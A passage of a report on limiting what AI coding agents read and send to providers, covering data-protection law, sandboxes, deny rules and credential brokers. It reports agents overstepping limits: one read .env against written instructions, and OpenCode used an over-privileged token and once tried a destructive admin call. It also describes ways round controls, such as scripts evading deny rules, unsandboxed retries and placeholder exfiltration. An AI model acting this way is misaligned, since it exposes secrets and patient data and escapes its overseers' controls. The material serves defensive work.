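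Neither case involved an agent, but the ICO reaches much the same conclusion about agents. In its view, there must be a justifiable reason for an agent to access information, and it should not get access "just because it might be useful in the future". In Sam-Bodden's experiment, a model repaired bugs no worse after nearly three quarters of the text was removed, which is also a reason to ask for evidence before accepting that more context is needed.

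Article 5(1)(b) requires a specified purpose, which weakens the case for giving an open-ended personal assistant wider access. Such access looks most defensible for this kind of tool, but mainly because the purpose is so vague that almost anything may turn out to be relevant to "helping with my work". The ICO acknowledges that minimisation may be hard for such systems. A user could still give the assistant broad access for a particular job, such as preparing a tax return, and withdraw it afterwards.

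Regulators enforce the data minimisation principle in ordinary cases. In 2024 the DPC reprimanded a short-term rental platform under Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR for requesting identity documents from someone who wanted their data erased, according to McCann Fitzgerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*. The DPC issued the reprimand even though an identity document would have helped the platform check who was asking. It did not impose a fine.

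### Security and transfers abroad

Data that pass the necessity test still need protection. Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk, such as encryption and pseudonymisation, and to test them regularly. Encrypting the connection protects a patient record on its way to the provider but does not reduce what the provider learns, because the model's servers receive readable text.

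Article 32 also covers some things that are not personal data. If the staging database holds copies of real patient records, protecting them includes protecting the staging password, even though the password contains no patient information.

Sending personal data from the EU to a provider outside it usually falls under the GDPR's separate rules on transfers. Unless the European Commission has found that the provider's country protects data adequately, the parties need safeguards, typically contract terms that the Commission has approved. For the United States, the Commission's finding covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that framework in September 2025, though DWF's *Newsletter Tech / Data* (2025) cautioned that this gave legal certainty only "for the moment".

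Remote access can also count as a transfer, so checking the location of the servers is not enough. Access by staff in China to European users' data was the main issue when the DPC fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* notes that the DPC also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and that TikTok appealed. A European firm considering ZCode would therefore have needed to ask where Z.ai could decrypt the archives as well as where Alibaba stored them.

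Personal data must be necessary for the purpose even when a valid transfer mechanism covers the upload. The 1,199 surplus patient records fail this test whether the provider's servers are in Dublin or Virginia.

### The legal force of the regulators' publications

The GDPR, court judgments and regulators' formal decisions bind organisations, but none of the publications on agents is binding. The AEPD's guide gives general advice and does not assess any particular use of an agent. It still matters in practice in Spain, where the AEPD enforces the GDPR and a firm that ignored the advice might have to explain what it did instead.

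The ICO's January report examines an emerging technology and has less force than formal guidance. In it, the ICO says it will set out its expectations for agents while developing a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. But the UK GDPR duties that the report restates already apply.

In France, the data-protection authority (CNIL) and the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) published a joint note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, on 20 July 2026. The note argues that AI agents dilute users' control over where their personal data go. It recommends keeping memory separate for each agent and each processing operation, filtering out misuse, and requiring human supervision of critical actions. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes the note as exploratory and non-binding.

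The French note is more useful on responsibility than on whether particular files are necessary. It points out that people may struggle to find out who is accountable when many agents exchange data. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's summary, it also distinguishes an agent's memory from the information used to handle a request, which the system deletes after carrying out the request. That doesn't describe coding agents well. Claude Code, for example, keeps session transcripts on the user's disk, and the provider may keep its own copy.

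Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its supervision of about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Companies take part voluntarily in this supervision, which is separate from formal investigations. The DPC tries to influence a product's design before any processing starts.

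The report has a chapter on minimisation, which the DPC counts among the areas where it secured significant improvements. Most of the engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC presents the report partly as guidelines for controllers, so companies under its supervision have reason to follow it even though it creates no new duties. The claim of improvement is the DPC's own assessment, and the period covered ends before the Grok Build and ZCode uploads came to light. The timing of the DPC's involvement is most relevant to agents, because a regulator that gets a default changed before launch protects every user, while a decision after an upload cannot bring the files back.

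The EDPS (2025), which supervises EU institutions, identifies specific risks to data minimisation and security in AI systems and pairs each with technical measures. Its guidance is for bodies such as the Commission, not private firms.

### Minimisation rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the requirements depend on the state and the type of data. For a clinic, the main law is usually HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. It has its own "minimum necessary" rule, and a company needs a specific contract to handle patient records for a clinic. California's and Maryland's general privacy laws exempt health information that HIPAA covers.

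Suppose instead that the firm makes booking software for gyms. Under most state privacy laws, a business may collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed to consumers, so a broad privacy notice can justify collecting a lot of data.

California's regulation is more demanding. A business must compare its purpose with what consumers would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business and the kind of information, or show that another disclosed purpose is compatible with the context. Whether its use of the information is necessary and proportionate then depends on the minimum information the purpose requires, the possible harm to consumers and any safeguards. A gym member might expect a software supplier to look into a failed booking, but probably not to send every member's date of birth to an AI company.

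*Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, explains that Maryland lets a business collect only the data it reasonably and proportionately needs to provide or maintain the specific product or service a consumer requested. For sensitive data, including health data, Maryland's statute requires strict necessity. The centre reported that, as of December 2025, other states and Congress had considered this stricter standard and rejected it.

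Maryland's rule is stricter than the GDPR in one respect. Under the GDPR, a controller measures necessity against a purpose that it chose itself, within limits. In Maryland, necessity is measured against what the customer asked for, which a company cannot widen by rewriting its privacy notice. The gym member asked for a working booking system, so sending the one record that breaks it could count as maintenance, but sending the rest of the file or training the provider's next model could not.

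### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Two of the changes would affect agents. One would amend the definition of personal data to make clear that the same information may be personal for one organisation and not for another, much as the Court held in *EDPS v SRB*. The other would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards that include minimisation.

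Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) predicted intense lobbying over the package. The DPC's annual report (DPC, 2026) noted a consensus that simplification should not weaken the fundamental right to data protection. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems thinks it would, warning in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

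The changes were still proposals when that article appeared on 21 September 2026, so firms should not plan as if they were law. They would also do little for the clinic firm, because its patient file names people and would remain personal data under either definition. Nor would a general statement about legitimate interests show that fixing a date bug requires 1,200 medical bookings. At the end of 2026, the Commission and the board of EU data-protection authorities are also due to publish guidelines on how the GDPR and the EU's AI Act apply together.

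### Source code and secrets

The five questions protect the clinic's patients much better than they protect the firm. If an agent uploads the whole repository without any patient records, data-protection law covers little beyond the programmers' names and email addresses. A password may be personal data if it belongs to a named person's account, but a key that one server uses to connect to another normally is not. The firm has to rely on other areas of law, each of which has gaps.

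Trade-secret law can cover source code. In the EU and the US, information qualifies if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sending code to a provider that has agreed to keep it confidential should not destroy that status. If a firm lets developers send code from personal accounts whose terms allow the provider to train on it, that would weaken the firm's argument that it took reasonable steps. Trade-secret law gives the firm a claim against someone who acquires, uses or discloses the code unlawfully, but it does not require a tool to send as little as possible.

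A contract can ban snapshot uploads, but it binds only the company that signs it. A large customer may be able to negotiate such a ban, but an individual developer usually accepts the provider's standard terms. A firm that uses the tool may also have promised its own customers to keep their code or business plans confidential. If an agent sends these to a provider, the firm can be in breach of contract even if the files contain no personal data.

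EU consumer law prohibits traders from misleading consumers through what they say or leave out, and US federal law bans deceptive business practices. If turning off a switch labelled "Improve the model" leaves repository uploads running, that could raise questions under both, depending on what the company told users about the switch. But the EU rules protect only people acting outside their trade, so they would generally not cover a freelance programmer at work.

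The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software products, contains the closest match to a data minimisation duty for code and secrets. Under the Act, a product may process data of any kind, "personal or other", only as far as its intended purpose requires. The Act's wording repeats the GDPR's minimisation test almost exactly but extends it to non-personal data. The Act also binds the manufacturer, which Article 25 of the GDPR does not. Commercial coding agents that people install on their computers should fall within its scope. The requirement is due to apply from 11 December 2027. Until then, a firm that wants to keep its code and keys from a provider depends largely on its contracts and on what it allows the agent to read.

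## Limiting the files and details a task can use

A tool cannot send a file that it cannot open. A file allowance, a list of the files an agent may read for one task, therefore protects source code and secrets as well as personal data, regardless of the provider's contract terms. The firm has to decide what goes on the list and how to enforce it. Enforcement is easier to get wrong, because many available controls cover only some of the ways an agent can read a file.

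### From a task to an allowance

The clinic's developer knows roughly where the source files for the date fix will be, so the allowance can start with folders:

1. Name the folders that the task plausibly involves, such as the booking code and its tests. Suppose these hold 80 of the 2,000 files.
2. Exclude sensitive files by name, wherever they are: `.env`, the patient file and the version history.
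3. If the agent needs anything else, have it ask for that file and give a reason.
4. Log each addition with the path, the reason, the time and the person who approved it, and cancel the addition when the task ends.

Existing products support parts of this. Claude Code starts with access to the folder where the user launched it, and the user can add another with `/add-dir`. A separate setting makes its file tools refuse everything outside those folders. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles for Codex, each with its own list of project folders. According to JetBrains' *aiignore*, Junie asks for approval before it opens a file listed in `.aiignore`, which is close to step 3.

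Logging takes more work. Zed lets a user approve a sandbox request for one action, for one conversation or permanently, but it saves only permanent approvals in its settings file. Claude Code can run a firm's own script before almost every tool call, and that script could log each call. But a search of the whole project would appear in the log as one command, without the names of the files it opened.

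Permanent approvals also defeat the purpose of limiting permissions to one task. If a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses "don't ask again", the approval covers every later session in that repository. After a few months of bug fixes, the agent may have permission to run far more commands than any single fix required.

### Where each limit takes effect

| Control | What enforces it | What it can miss |
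|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing except the model's compliance | Any read |
| Ignore file | The tool's built-in file functions | Terminal commands and add-ons |
| Deny rule | The tool, before it carries out a request | Searches and scripts that open files without naming them |
| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system, while a command runs | Anything that the product runs outside the sandbox |

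A written instruction is only text in the model's context, and an agent may not follow it. In April 2026, a developer was using Claude through Cursor on a project whose `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, included an instruction not to read `.env`. The agent read `.env` anyway, which sent its contents to the provider.

The developer's colleagues looked for something stronger. They had heard of a `.claudeignore` file but doubted that it worked. One proposed changing the operating system permissions on the file they wanted to protect so that the agent could not open it, though that might also have stopped the application from running its tests. The official method was a deny rule, but an agent could get round it by writing a script. Anthropic's current documentation confirms that a `.claudeignore` file has no effect in Claude Code and that deny rules do not cover scripts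 that open files themselves. According to the same documentation, instructions to the model "don't change what Claude Code allows".

Cursor has a working ignore file, `.cursorignore`, and ignores `.env` files by default. But Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools (add-ons that connect an agent to other programs) may still read ignored files. Cursor's sandbox can apply the ignore list to terminal commands too, but only in a Git repository, so a developer working on a copy of the project without Git would lose that protection. Cursor staff explained in the forum thread *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository* that without this limit, the sandbox might have to scan an entire home folder.

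GitHub's equivalent, content exclusion, is available only to business customers, and its coverage depends on where they use Copilot. In August 2026, GitHub still listed agent mode in Visual Studio Code and other editors as unsupported. In September, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced support in the Copilot app and the command-line tool. Even where Copilot supports exclusions, they have gaps. For example, the editor may pass on type information from an excluded file, and exclusions do not apply to symbolic links, which are shortcuts to other files.

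Deny rules are stronger because Claude Code checks them before it acts. The rule `Read(.env)` stops the built-in file tools from opening any file of that name in the project, and blocks recognisable commands such as `cat .env`. However, it misses commands that read a file without naming it. If the clinic's agent runs `grep -r STAGING .`, which searches every file in the project for that word, the rule does not match and the line with the staging password appears in the output. A deny rule on the patient file fails similarly when the agent runs the failing test, because the test is a separate program that opens the file itself. Both failures can happen without the agent trying to evade the rules.

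Subagents can also lead to accidental uploads. An agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second model session with its own context. If the developer typed "stay out of the patient folder" in the conversation, the subagent may not receive that instruction unless the first agent passes it on. A rule that the program enforces does not depend on the first agent passing it on. Claude Code also lets users disable particular subagents.

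### What a sandbox covers

An operating-system sandbox restricts a running command and every program it starts. The same limits apply regardless of the command's wording, whether it is `cat`, `grep -r` or a test script.

Claude Code has such a sandbox, but Anthropic leaves it off by default and does not offer it on native Windows. Even when the sandbox is on, its default settings limit where commands can write but let them read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives a stricter configuration that blocks commands from reading the user's home folder, except for the current project. The clinic would still have to block `.env` and the patient file, since both are inside the project.

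The sandbox also covers only shell commands, not Claude Code's own file tools or MCP servers. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The remedy is to use deny rules with the sandbox. Claude Code adds these rules to the sandbox's configuration, so a single rule against reading `.env` applies to both the file tools and shell commands.

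Two defaults can still let commands run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the firm has set `failIfUnavailable`. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also allows the retry without a prompt. At the clinic, the sandbox would block the test from opening the patient file, the agent would retry, and an old approval for running tests would let the retried test open the file. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries.

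Codex enforces some of these limits more strictly. OpenAI's documentation, which still described permission profiles as a beta feature in July 2026, includes an example that blocks access to the whole disk except the project folders and the system files that common tools need. If a Mac cannot enforce the chosen profile, Codex refuses to run the command. On Linux and Windows, however, Codex may have to find the files that match a pattern such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts, and it searches only to a set depth, so a more deeply nested file could remain readable. Connectors and MCP servers have separate controls in Codex too.

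An AI tool can still send local data to its provider when the commands it runs have no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that commands Codex runs on the user's machine have no network access by default. This stops a command from contacting other servers, but Codex still sends the command's output to OpenAI in the next model turn.

The most complete limit is to run the whole tool in an isolated environment (a container or virtual machine) that holds only a copy of the allowed folders. If the copy leaves out the version history, even a snapshot upload like Grok Build's could contain only the allowed files. The firm can check any of these setups with the canary test if the test includes a search of the whole project.

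### The cost of a missing file

The obvious objection to an allowance is that nobody, including the agent, knows at the start which files a task will need. Two users' complaints show what can happen when a product restricts files without that knowledge. In *Agent Sandbox missing certain files*, a Cursor user working on a database migration in November 2025 reported that the sandbox seemed to lack `.env` or other files that Git ignores. *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* describes a similar problem in Google's coding tool. The sandbox hid everything on the project's `.gitignore` list, including installed libraries that the code needed to run. The agent could still read those files directly through its other tools, so the restriction broke the user's terminal without keeping the files from the agent.

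`.gitignore` is a poor basis for deciding which files a task can use. It usually lists installed libraries, which are harmless, but it doesn't list the clinic's patient file, because someone committed that file to the repository.

An agent that cannot open a module may guess how the module behaves and write a fix that passes the test but breaks something else, so the failure may go unnoticed. A refusal should therefore state that the file exists and how to request it, so that the agent does not proceed as if the file were absent.

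According to lecture slides from UT Austin, approval requests cause prompt fatigue, in which users click "yes" without reading. Granting access a folder at a time reduces the number of prompts, as does searching in two steps. A small search program first looks through the code outside the allowed folders and sends the provider only the paths of matching files, not the matching lines. The agent then requests the files it needs.

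The objection doesn't justify access to everything, because sending too much can do more harm than withholding too much. Withholding a source file may mean an extra prompt and a few minutes' delay for the developer, or at worst a bad fix that a reviewer has to catch. Sending the patient file exposes the data of 1,200 people, and no later step can reverse that. The difference in harm is smaller for ordinary source code, so a firm with good contract terms might reasonably allow the entire source tree and exclude only secrets and personal data.

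### Sending less of a permitted file

A file that the agent is allowed to read can still contain details that the model does not need. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, developed a way to measure how many. They define the minimum as the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a useful answer. For each personal detail there are three options: keep it, generalise it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it and leave a placeholder. With n details there are 3ⁿ possible versions, which is 59,049 for ten details, so the method avoids trying them all:

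1. Test each detail separately, leaving the others unchanged. If the answer fails both when the detail is removed and when it is generalised, mark the detail as one to keep.
2. Start from the version with as much removed as step 1 permits, and test the answer.
3. If the answer fails, create new versions that each reveal one detail slightly more, and put them in a queue with the most private first.
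4. Test the versions in that order and stop at the first one that works. If none does, keep the original prompt.

A small model was trained to judge which of two versions was more private. It agreed with human raters 71% of the time, and 89% of the time on pairs where at least 80% of the raters agreed with each other. The raters reached that level of agreement in fewer than half of cases, so what counts as "least revealing" is partly a matter of opinion.

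The test material was 315 real chatbot messages from two collections, ShareGPT and WildChat, and 218 multiple-choice questions from a medical and a legal dataset, MedQA and CaseHOLD. For the chatbot messages, GPT-4o judged whether the answer was still as good. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to answer correctly five times out of five. Zhou and colleagues ran the search for nine models. These are four of the results for the chatbot messages:

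| Model answering the prompt | Details removed | Generalised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

GPT-4.1 could answer the multiple-choice questions with 98% of the details removed entirely. Larger models generally needed less detail, which helps with data minimisation because they are the ones that usually run on a provider's servers.

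Removal also protected the details fairly well. When two other models tried to guess the original details from the surrounding text, they recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of the removed details, depending on the dataset, and 5.6% to 14.9% of the generalised ones.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked the same models to choose the minimum directly, without a search. Most of the choices revealed more than the search had shown to be necessary for GPT-5. The models tended to generalise details they could have removed, even when they were told that removal protected more. It would therefore be unwise to let an agent judge for itself which personal details it needs.

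A firm also cannot simply run the search before each request. For open-ended tasks, the search compares each answer with the model's answer to the original prompt, so a remote model would have to receive every detail first. The firm can instead use the search to measure how much detail a type of task needs, ideally on invented data, and then write a fixed filter from the results. The evidence for coding is also indirect. The researchers left out messages consisting mainly of code, and they kept only those multiple-choice questions that all nine models could already answer.

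### A local model that asks for advice

Another approach keeps the files on the user's computer, where a small model reads and edits the code. When the small model gets stuck, it sends a question to a stronger remote model, which has no access to the repository. The question can still reveal private information, because the local model may include private names or code in it. Jiang and colleagues trained a local model, Qwen3.5-9B, to describe these by their role instead. A question might mention "a user-scoped cache key" without giving the key's name in the code.

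They built the training examples from repairs that had succeeded:

1. Take a question that the local model had asked during the repair.
2. Have another model rewrite it without the private names but with the technical details.
3. Check that the rewrite reveals fewer private names than the original.
4. Restore the repair to the moment of the question, get the remote model's answer to the rewrite, and let the local model finish.
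5. Keep the rewrite only if the repaired code passes its tests.

For the main results, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on 300 such examples combined with ordinary repair steps. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the remote adviser. A copied fragment in this table is a run of five tokens copied exactly from the code.

| Local model | Issues solved | Runs with a question | Private names per question | Copied fragments per question |
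|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no adviser | 25.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Untrained, free to ask | 24.6% | 4.8% | 4.42 | 8.4 |
| Untrained, told to protect private names | 23.8% | 1.4% | 4.64 | 9.5 |
| Untrained, with automatic masking of names | 25.0% | 4.6% | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Trained | 37.6% | 7.4% | 1.20 | 5.9 |

The third row shows why judging a tool by the total amount it sends can be misleading. Telling the untrained model to protect private names reduced that total, but only because the model asked fewer questions. Each question revealed slightly more than before. Jiang and colleagues call this "privacy by silence" and recommend reporting how often a model asks questions alongside what each question reveals.

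Questions can also leave out too much. Without steps 4 and 5, the trained model's questions revealed even fewer private names (1.60 instead of 2.31), but it solved only 22.4% of issues instead of 40.6%. (Both figures are with a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8.) It did worse than the untrained model working alone. The trained model had probably learned to omit details that the repair depended on.

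Most of the improvement came from training the model. The trained model solved 36.2% of issues without an adviser, and DeepSeek's advice added only 1.4 percentage points. Remote models that read the code directly can solve many more of these issues, so a firm that chose this arrangement would give up a good deal of capability for privacy.

The privacy measurements are also narrow. They count only names and code that appear word for word in a question, not what a provider could infer from the description. They were designed for code, so a patient's name in a question would not necessarily count as a leak. The model that rewrites the training questions receives the originals, so a firm training on its own private code would have to run that model itself.

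### The patient file

At the clinic, the allowance first cuts the 2,000 files to 80. If searches return only names, the agent might then open little more than the six source files it needs. The staging password can stay out of the context if another program supplies it when the test runs. No folder rule handles the patient file well. If the sandbox blocks it, the test cannot run and the agent never sees the fault, but if the sandbox allows it, the error message prints a patient's record.

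Cutting the record down to the date helps, but the date has to stay exactly as written because its faulty format is the bug. Replacing it with "a date in the 1980s" would hide the fault. Step 1 of the search by Zhou and colleagues would mark the date as a detail to keep.

The firm could instead run the test through a script outside the agent's sandbox that returns only a pass or fail and the faulty date. Claude Code lets named commands run outside its sandbox, but Anthropic warns that if the agent can edit a script, it can change the script and then run it with the user's full access. Even if the script is protected, the test runs booking code that the agent is supposed to edit, and that code could copy patient records into a file the agent can read. The test therefore needs a second sandbox that can open the patient file but cannot write to the project or use the network.

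For a single bug, it is simpler for the developer to find the faulty date with a local script and copy it into an invented record. The agent can then work on that record while the real file stays blocked. This fails when the bug also depends on something in the real record that the developer has not noticed. Someone then has to decide whether to give the agent more of the real record.

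## Keeping passwords and keys out of the model's context

The clinic's failing test has to log in to the staging database, but the model can fix the code without seeing the password, as long as the test can run. With secret injection, another program supplies a credential to a program or request only when it runs, so the credential need not appear in the model's context. Without secret injection, blocking the agent from `.env` would usually break the test.

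### Two ways to supply the staging password

A secrets manager is a program that stores credentials in encrypted form and releases them to authorised users. It can start a test that needs a password and place the password in the test's environment, a set of named values that a program receives at launch. The agent requests the command that runs the test, but neither that command nor any project file contains the password.

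The alternative is a broker, also called a credential proxy, which never gives the test the password. The test connects to the broker, which logs in to the database, forwards the query and returns the rows. Brokers also work for web services. In an example from ZenML, a company that makes tools for running AI systems, an agent requests a page from an internal wiki without having the wiki's access token. A broker adds the token to the request in a header (a labelled line at the start), and the wiki accepts the request.

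In one run of the clinic's test, these parties could read the password:

| Step | Secrets manager supplies it at launch | Broker adds it to the connection |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks the tool to run the test | Secrets manager | Broker |
| The test starts | Secrets manager, the test, and any program the test starts | Broker |
| The test queries the staging database | Secrets manager, the test, its child programs and the database | Broker and database |
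| The test prints its results | Also the agent tool, if the output contains the password | Broker and database, unless the database's reply repeats the password |
| The tool sends the output in the next model turn | Also the provider, if the output contains the password | Broker and database, with the same exception |

A broker keeps the password from the agent only if the agent cannot read the broker's files or memory. If the broker keeps its passwords in a settings file that the agent's commands can open, the agent can read them there just as it could in `.env`.

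### If the agent can print its environment

Any program can read its own environment, and the programs it starts normally inherit a copy. If the developer starts the agent itself through the secrets manager, every command the agent runs receives the password. Running `env`, which lists the whole environment, then puts the password in the context. An agent has a good reason to run `env` when it is trying to work out why a connection fails.

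In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether coding agents follow a file of written rules, and mistakenly left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment. In one run, the coding agent OpenCode listed its environment and printed all four keys. OpenCode was using a DeepSeek model, so the next model turn would normally have sent DeepSeek its competitors' keys. The keys were printed once in about 800 recorded steps, and no agent used another company's key.

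According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an agent's environment commonly holds API keys, database addresses and cloud credentials that someone deliberately supplied when setting the agent up. A thief who reads the environment can therefore get the secrets of many services at once. A log of opened files, like the one grith kept, would miss this because reading the environment does not show up as a file access.

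An agent can also pass environment variables to a tool without printing them. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, includes a case based on an entry in Claude Code's issue tracker. In this case, a tool that counts errors requests the raw environment variables, which it does not need. If the agent provides them, the tool's server receives every secret they contain.

Some products filter environment variables. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex automatically withholds variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names from the commands it runs. A variable called `STAGING_PASSWORD` would get through, as would `DATABASE_URL`, a common name for a database address that often includes the password. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, recommends passing on only a few basic variables and explicitly blocking names like these. Vaughan also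 warns that Codex saves API keys to disk in plain text as part of a snapshot of the shell, so filtering what commands receive is not enough alone.

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the full environment, including tokens, according to Jiangren's tutorial *Claude Code Sandboxing*. To protect credentials, the user has to configure a separate setting, which can either withhold a credential or show commands a placeholder and have a proxy add the real value.

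Starting only the test through the secrets manager is safer, because the agent's other commands then never receive the password. But the test runs code that the agent is editing. Programmers often print the configuration while debugging, and if the agent adds a line that does this, the test will print the password. An attacker could get the same line added through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads.

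### Secrets in logs, errors and test output

Careless printing of credentials seems to be a bigger problem than theft. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found credential leaks in 520. Skills are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents. Of the 1,371 issues classed as vulnerabilities rather than malicious code, 1,007 came from debugging statements that printed a credential.

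In ordinary software, a statement that prints a password puts it on the developer's screen or in a local log. In an agent, the tool adds the printed text to the model's context. When Chen and colleagues ran the 520 skills with fake credentials, they could exploit the leak in 466 of them, nearly always during routine use and without special privileges.

Error messages can also expose passwords, though less visibly. Many database libraries accept a single address that contains the user name, password and server. If the connection fails and the error message includes that address, the password appears in the message, so the clinic's password could reach the provider when the staging server is down. A failed test that prints the expected and actual configuration can have the same effect.

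Redaction catches some leaked secrets. Dotenvx's *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code* describes a command that starts Claude Code with the real secrets in its environment and replaces any matching value that Claude prints with `[REDACTED]`. A filter that looks for exact values will miss a password that a program has encoded or split over two lines. Dotenvx's command also wraps the whole agent, so it may redact the password on the developer's screen only after the provider has received it. A script that wraps only the test and redacts its output would act before the tool sends that output to the provider.

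Scanning the repository for secrets does not catch those an agent leaks in its output. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that scanners examine stored files, and an agent's output may never be saved in a form they can scan. Setting up the protection can also leave a copy of a secret where an agent may be able to read it. Docker's *Credentials* warns that typing a secret as part of one of its setup commands records it in the shell history file.

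### Limiting what a broker will do

A broker avoids most of these leaks because the test has no password to print. The agent can still do anything the broker will do on its behalf, so the broker needs its own limits.

A broker that adds credentials to an agent's requests has to tie each credential to a destination. If it added a credential to every request, the agent could send a request to a website that repeats back whatever it receives, and read the credential in the reply. Docker's broker runs on the user's machine, outside the agent's sandbox. Programs in the sandbox find the placeholder `proxy-managed` where they expect a service's key, and the broker writes the real key into the header only for requests to that service's domains.

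Docker also has an experimental option for services that do not fit this arrangement. With it, the broker replaces a placeholder with the secret anywhere the placeholder appears in a request to the chosen domain, including the body. On a site that stores what users write, an agent could post the placeholder as a comment, the broker would replace it with the secret, and the agent could then read the secret in its comment. Restricting the replacement to one header prevents this, and removing known credentials from replies adds some protection.

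Limits on actions matter as much as limits on destinations. In one of Dhuri's test settings, the agent's own credential had expired, and the repository also contained a token with much broader access. Without the rules file, OpenCode used that token in all five runs. With the rules file, it tried once to call a destructive function with an administrator's token from a backup file, but a filter in front of the service blocked the request. Five runs are too few to conclude much about the rules file, but they suggest that an agent may use any access available to it to finish a task. A broker with a powerful token would make that token's access available to the agent too.

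Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a broker between the agent's Git program and GitHub. The Git program has only a limited credential for the broker. The broker checks the requested action, for example that the agent is pushing code only to the configured branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Even a well-restricted broker does not stop an agent from sending out other data. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that the agent can send data to any domain on the broker's list. An agent allowed to write to GitHub could paste patient records into a public bug report without holding a GitHub token.

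Encryption makes brokers harder to set up. Before a broker can add a header to an encrypted web request, it has to decrypt the request, as the proxy did in the capture tests of Grok Build. The broker can then read everything the agent sends through it, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. If they have no direct route to the internet, their requests fail without leaking anything.

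For databases, Anthropic suggests a custom tool instead. The agent calls the tool, and a service outside the agent's sandbox makes the authenticated request. This needs no decryption, and the firm can offer a few fixed operations in place of general access.

### Evidence from three systems

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, published the most detailed of these designs in April. Their broker gives the agent a handle, a temporary reference that permits one kind of action and is useless outside the session. A request goes like this:

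1. The agent opens a session, and the broker uses the operating system to check which process is calling.
2. The agent asks for a capability, such as sending one type of request to one path on `api.example.com` with a named key.
3. The broker checks the request against its policy. It can allow it, refuse it or demand further approval.
4. The agent uses the handle and supplies the content of the request.
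5. The broker checks the handle's expiry and remaining uses, the destination and the format of the content. It then adds the key, sends the request and removes credentials from the reply.
6. The broker records the action in a log designed to reveal tampering.

For SSH, a protocol for running commands on another computer, the broker runs the command itself and accepts only approved hosts and commands. Docker's more permissive approach keeps the private SSH key outside the sandbox but lets programs inside request signatures made with it. Jin and colleagues rejected that design because an agent that can request signatures can still log in with the key, and misuse is hard to limit.

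The CapSeal paper compares its system with two others that gave the agent its credentials directly. The tests used scripted prompts and servers on the local machine. On prompts written to extract a web API key, both of the other systems leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. The result is clear but unsurprising, since the agent in CapSeal had no key to reveal.

The other security tests showed no advantage for CapSeal. None of the three systems leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorised request, so the experiment could not show whether CapSeal's limits on destinations and actions prevent such requests. All three completed every legitimate request, and CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 to an SSH command. Performance is therefore not much of an objection, at least for requests this simple.

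Some of the work on CapSeal was still only planned. Jin and colleagues describe running the broker in protected hardware as if that version existed, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the prototype does not include hardware-backed storage. They also left tests of SSH on real remote hosts for later.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company. An audit on 11 March found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file, a cloud key in another's, and two configuration files that any account on the machine could read. Maiti, an executive at the health technology company Commure, proposes running a broker in a separate container beside each agent. The agent would send a request to a local address, and the broker would add the key, check the destination and forward the request.

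Maiti's summary describes this architecture as deployed, but the detailed account does not show that the broker was. In a comparison table of the company's successive setups, credentials are stored first in start-up files and then in `.env` files with tighter permissions. The broker appears only in the last column, which describes a setup the company was still migrating to. The company fixed the four most serious findings on the day it found them, by removing the exported keys and correcting file permissions. Some `.env` files with tokens were still on the list of open findings.

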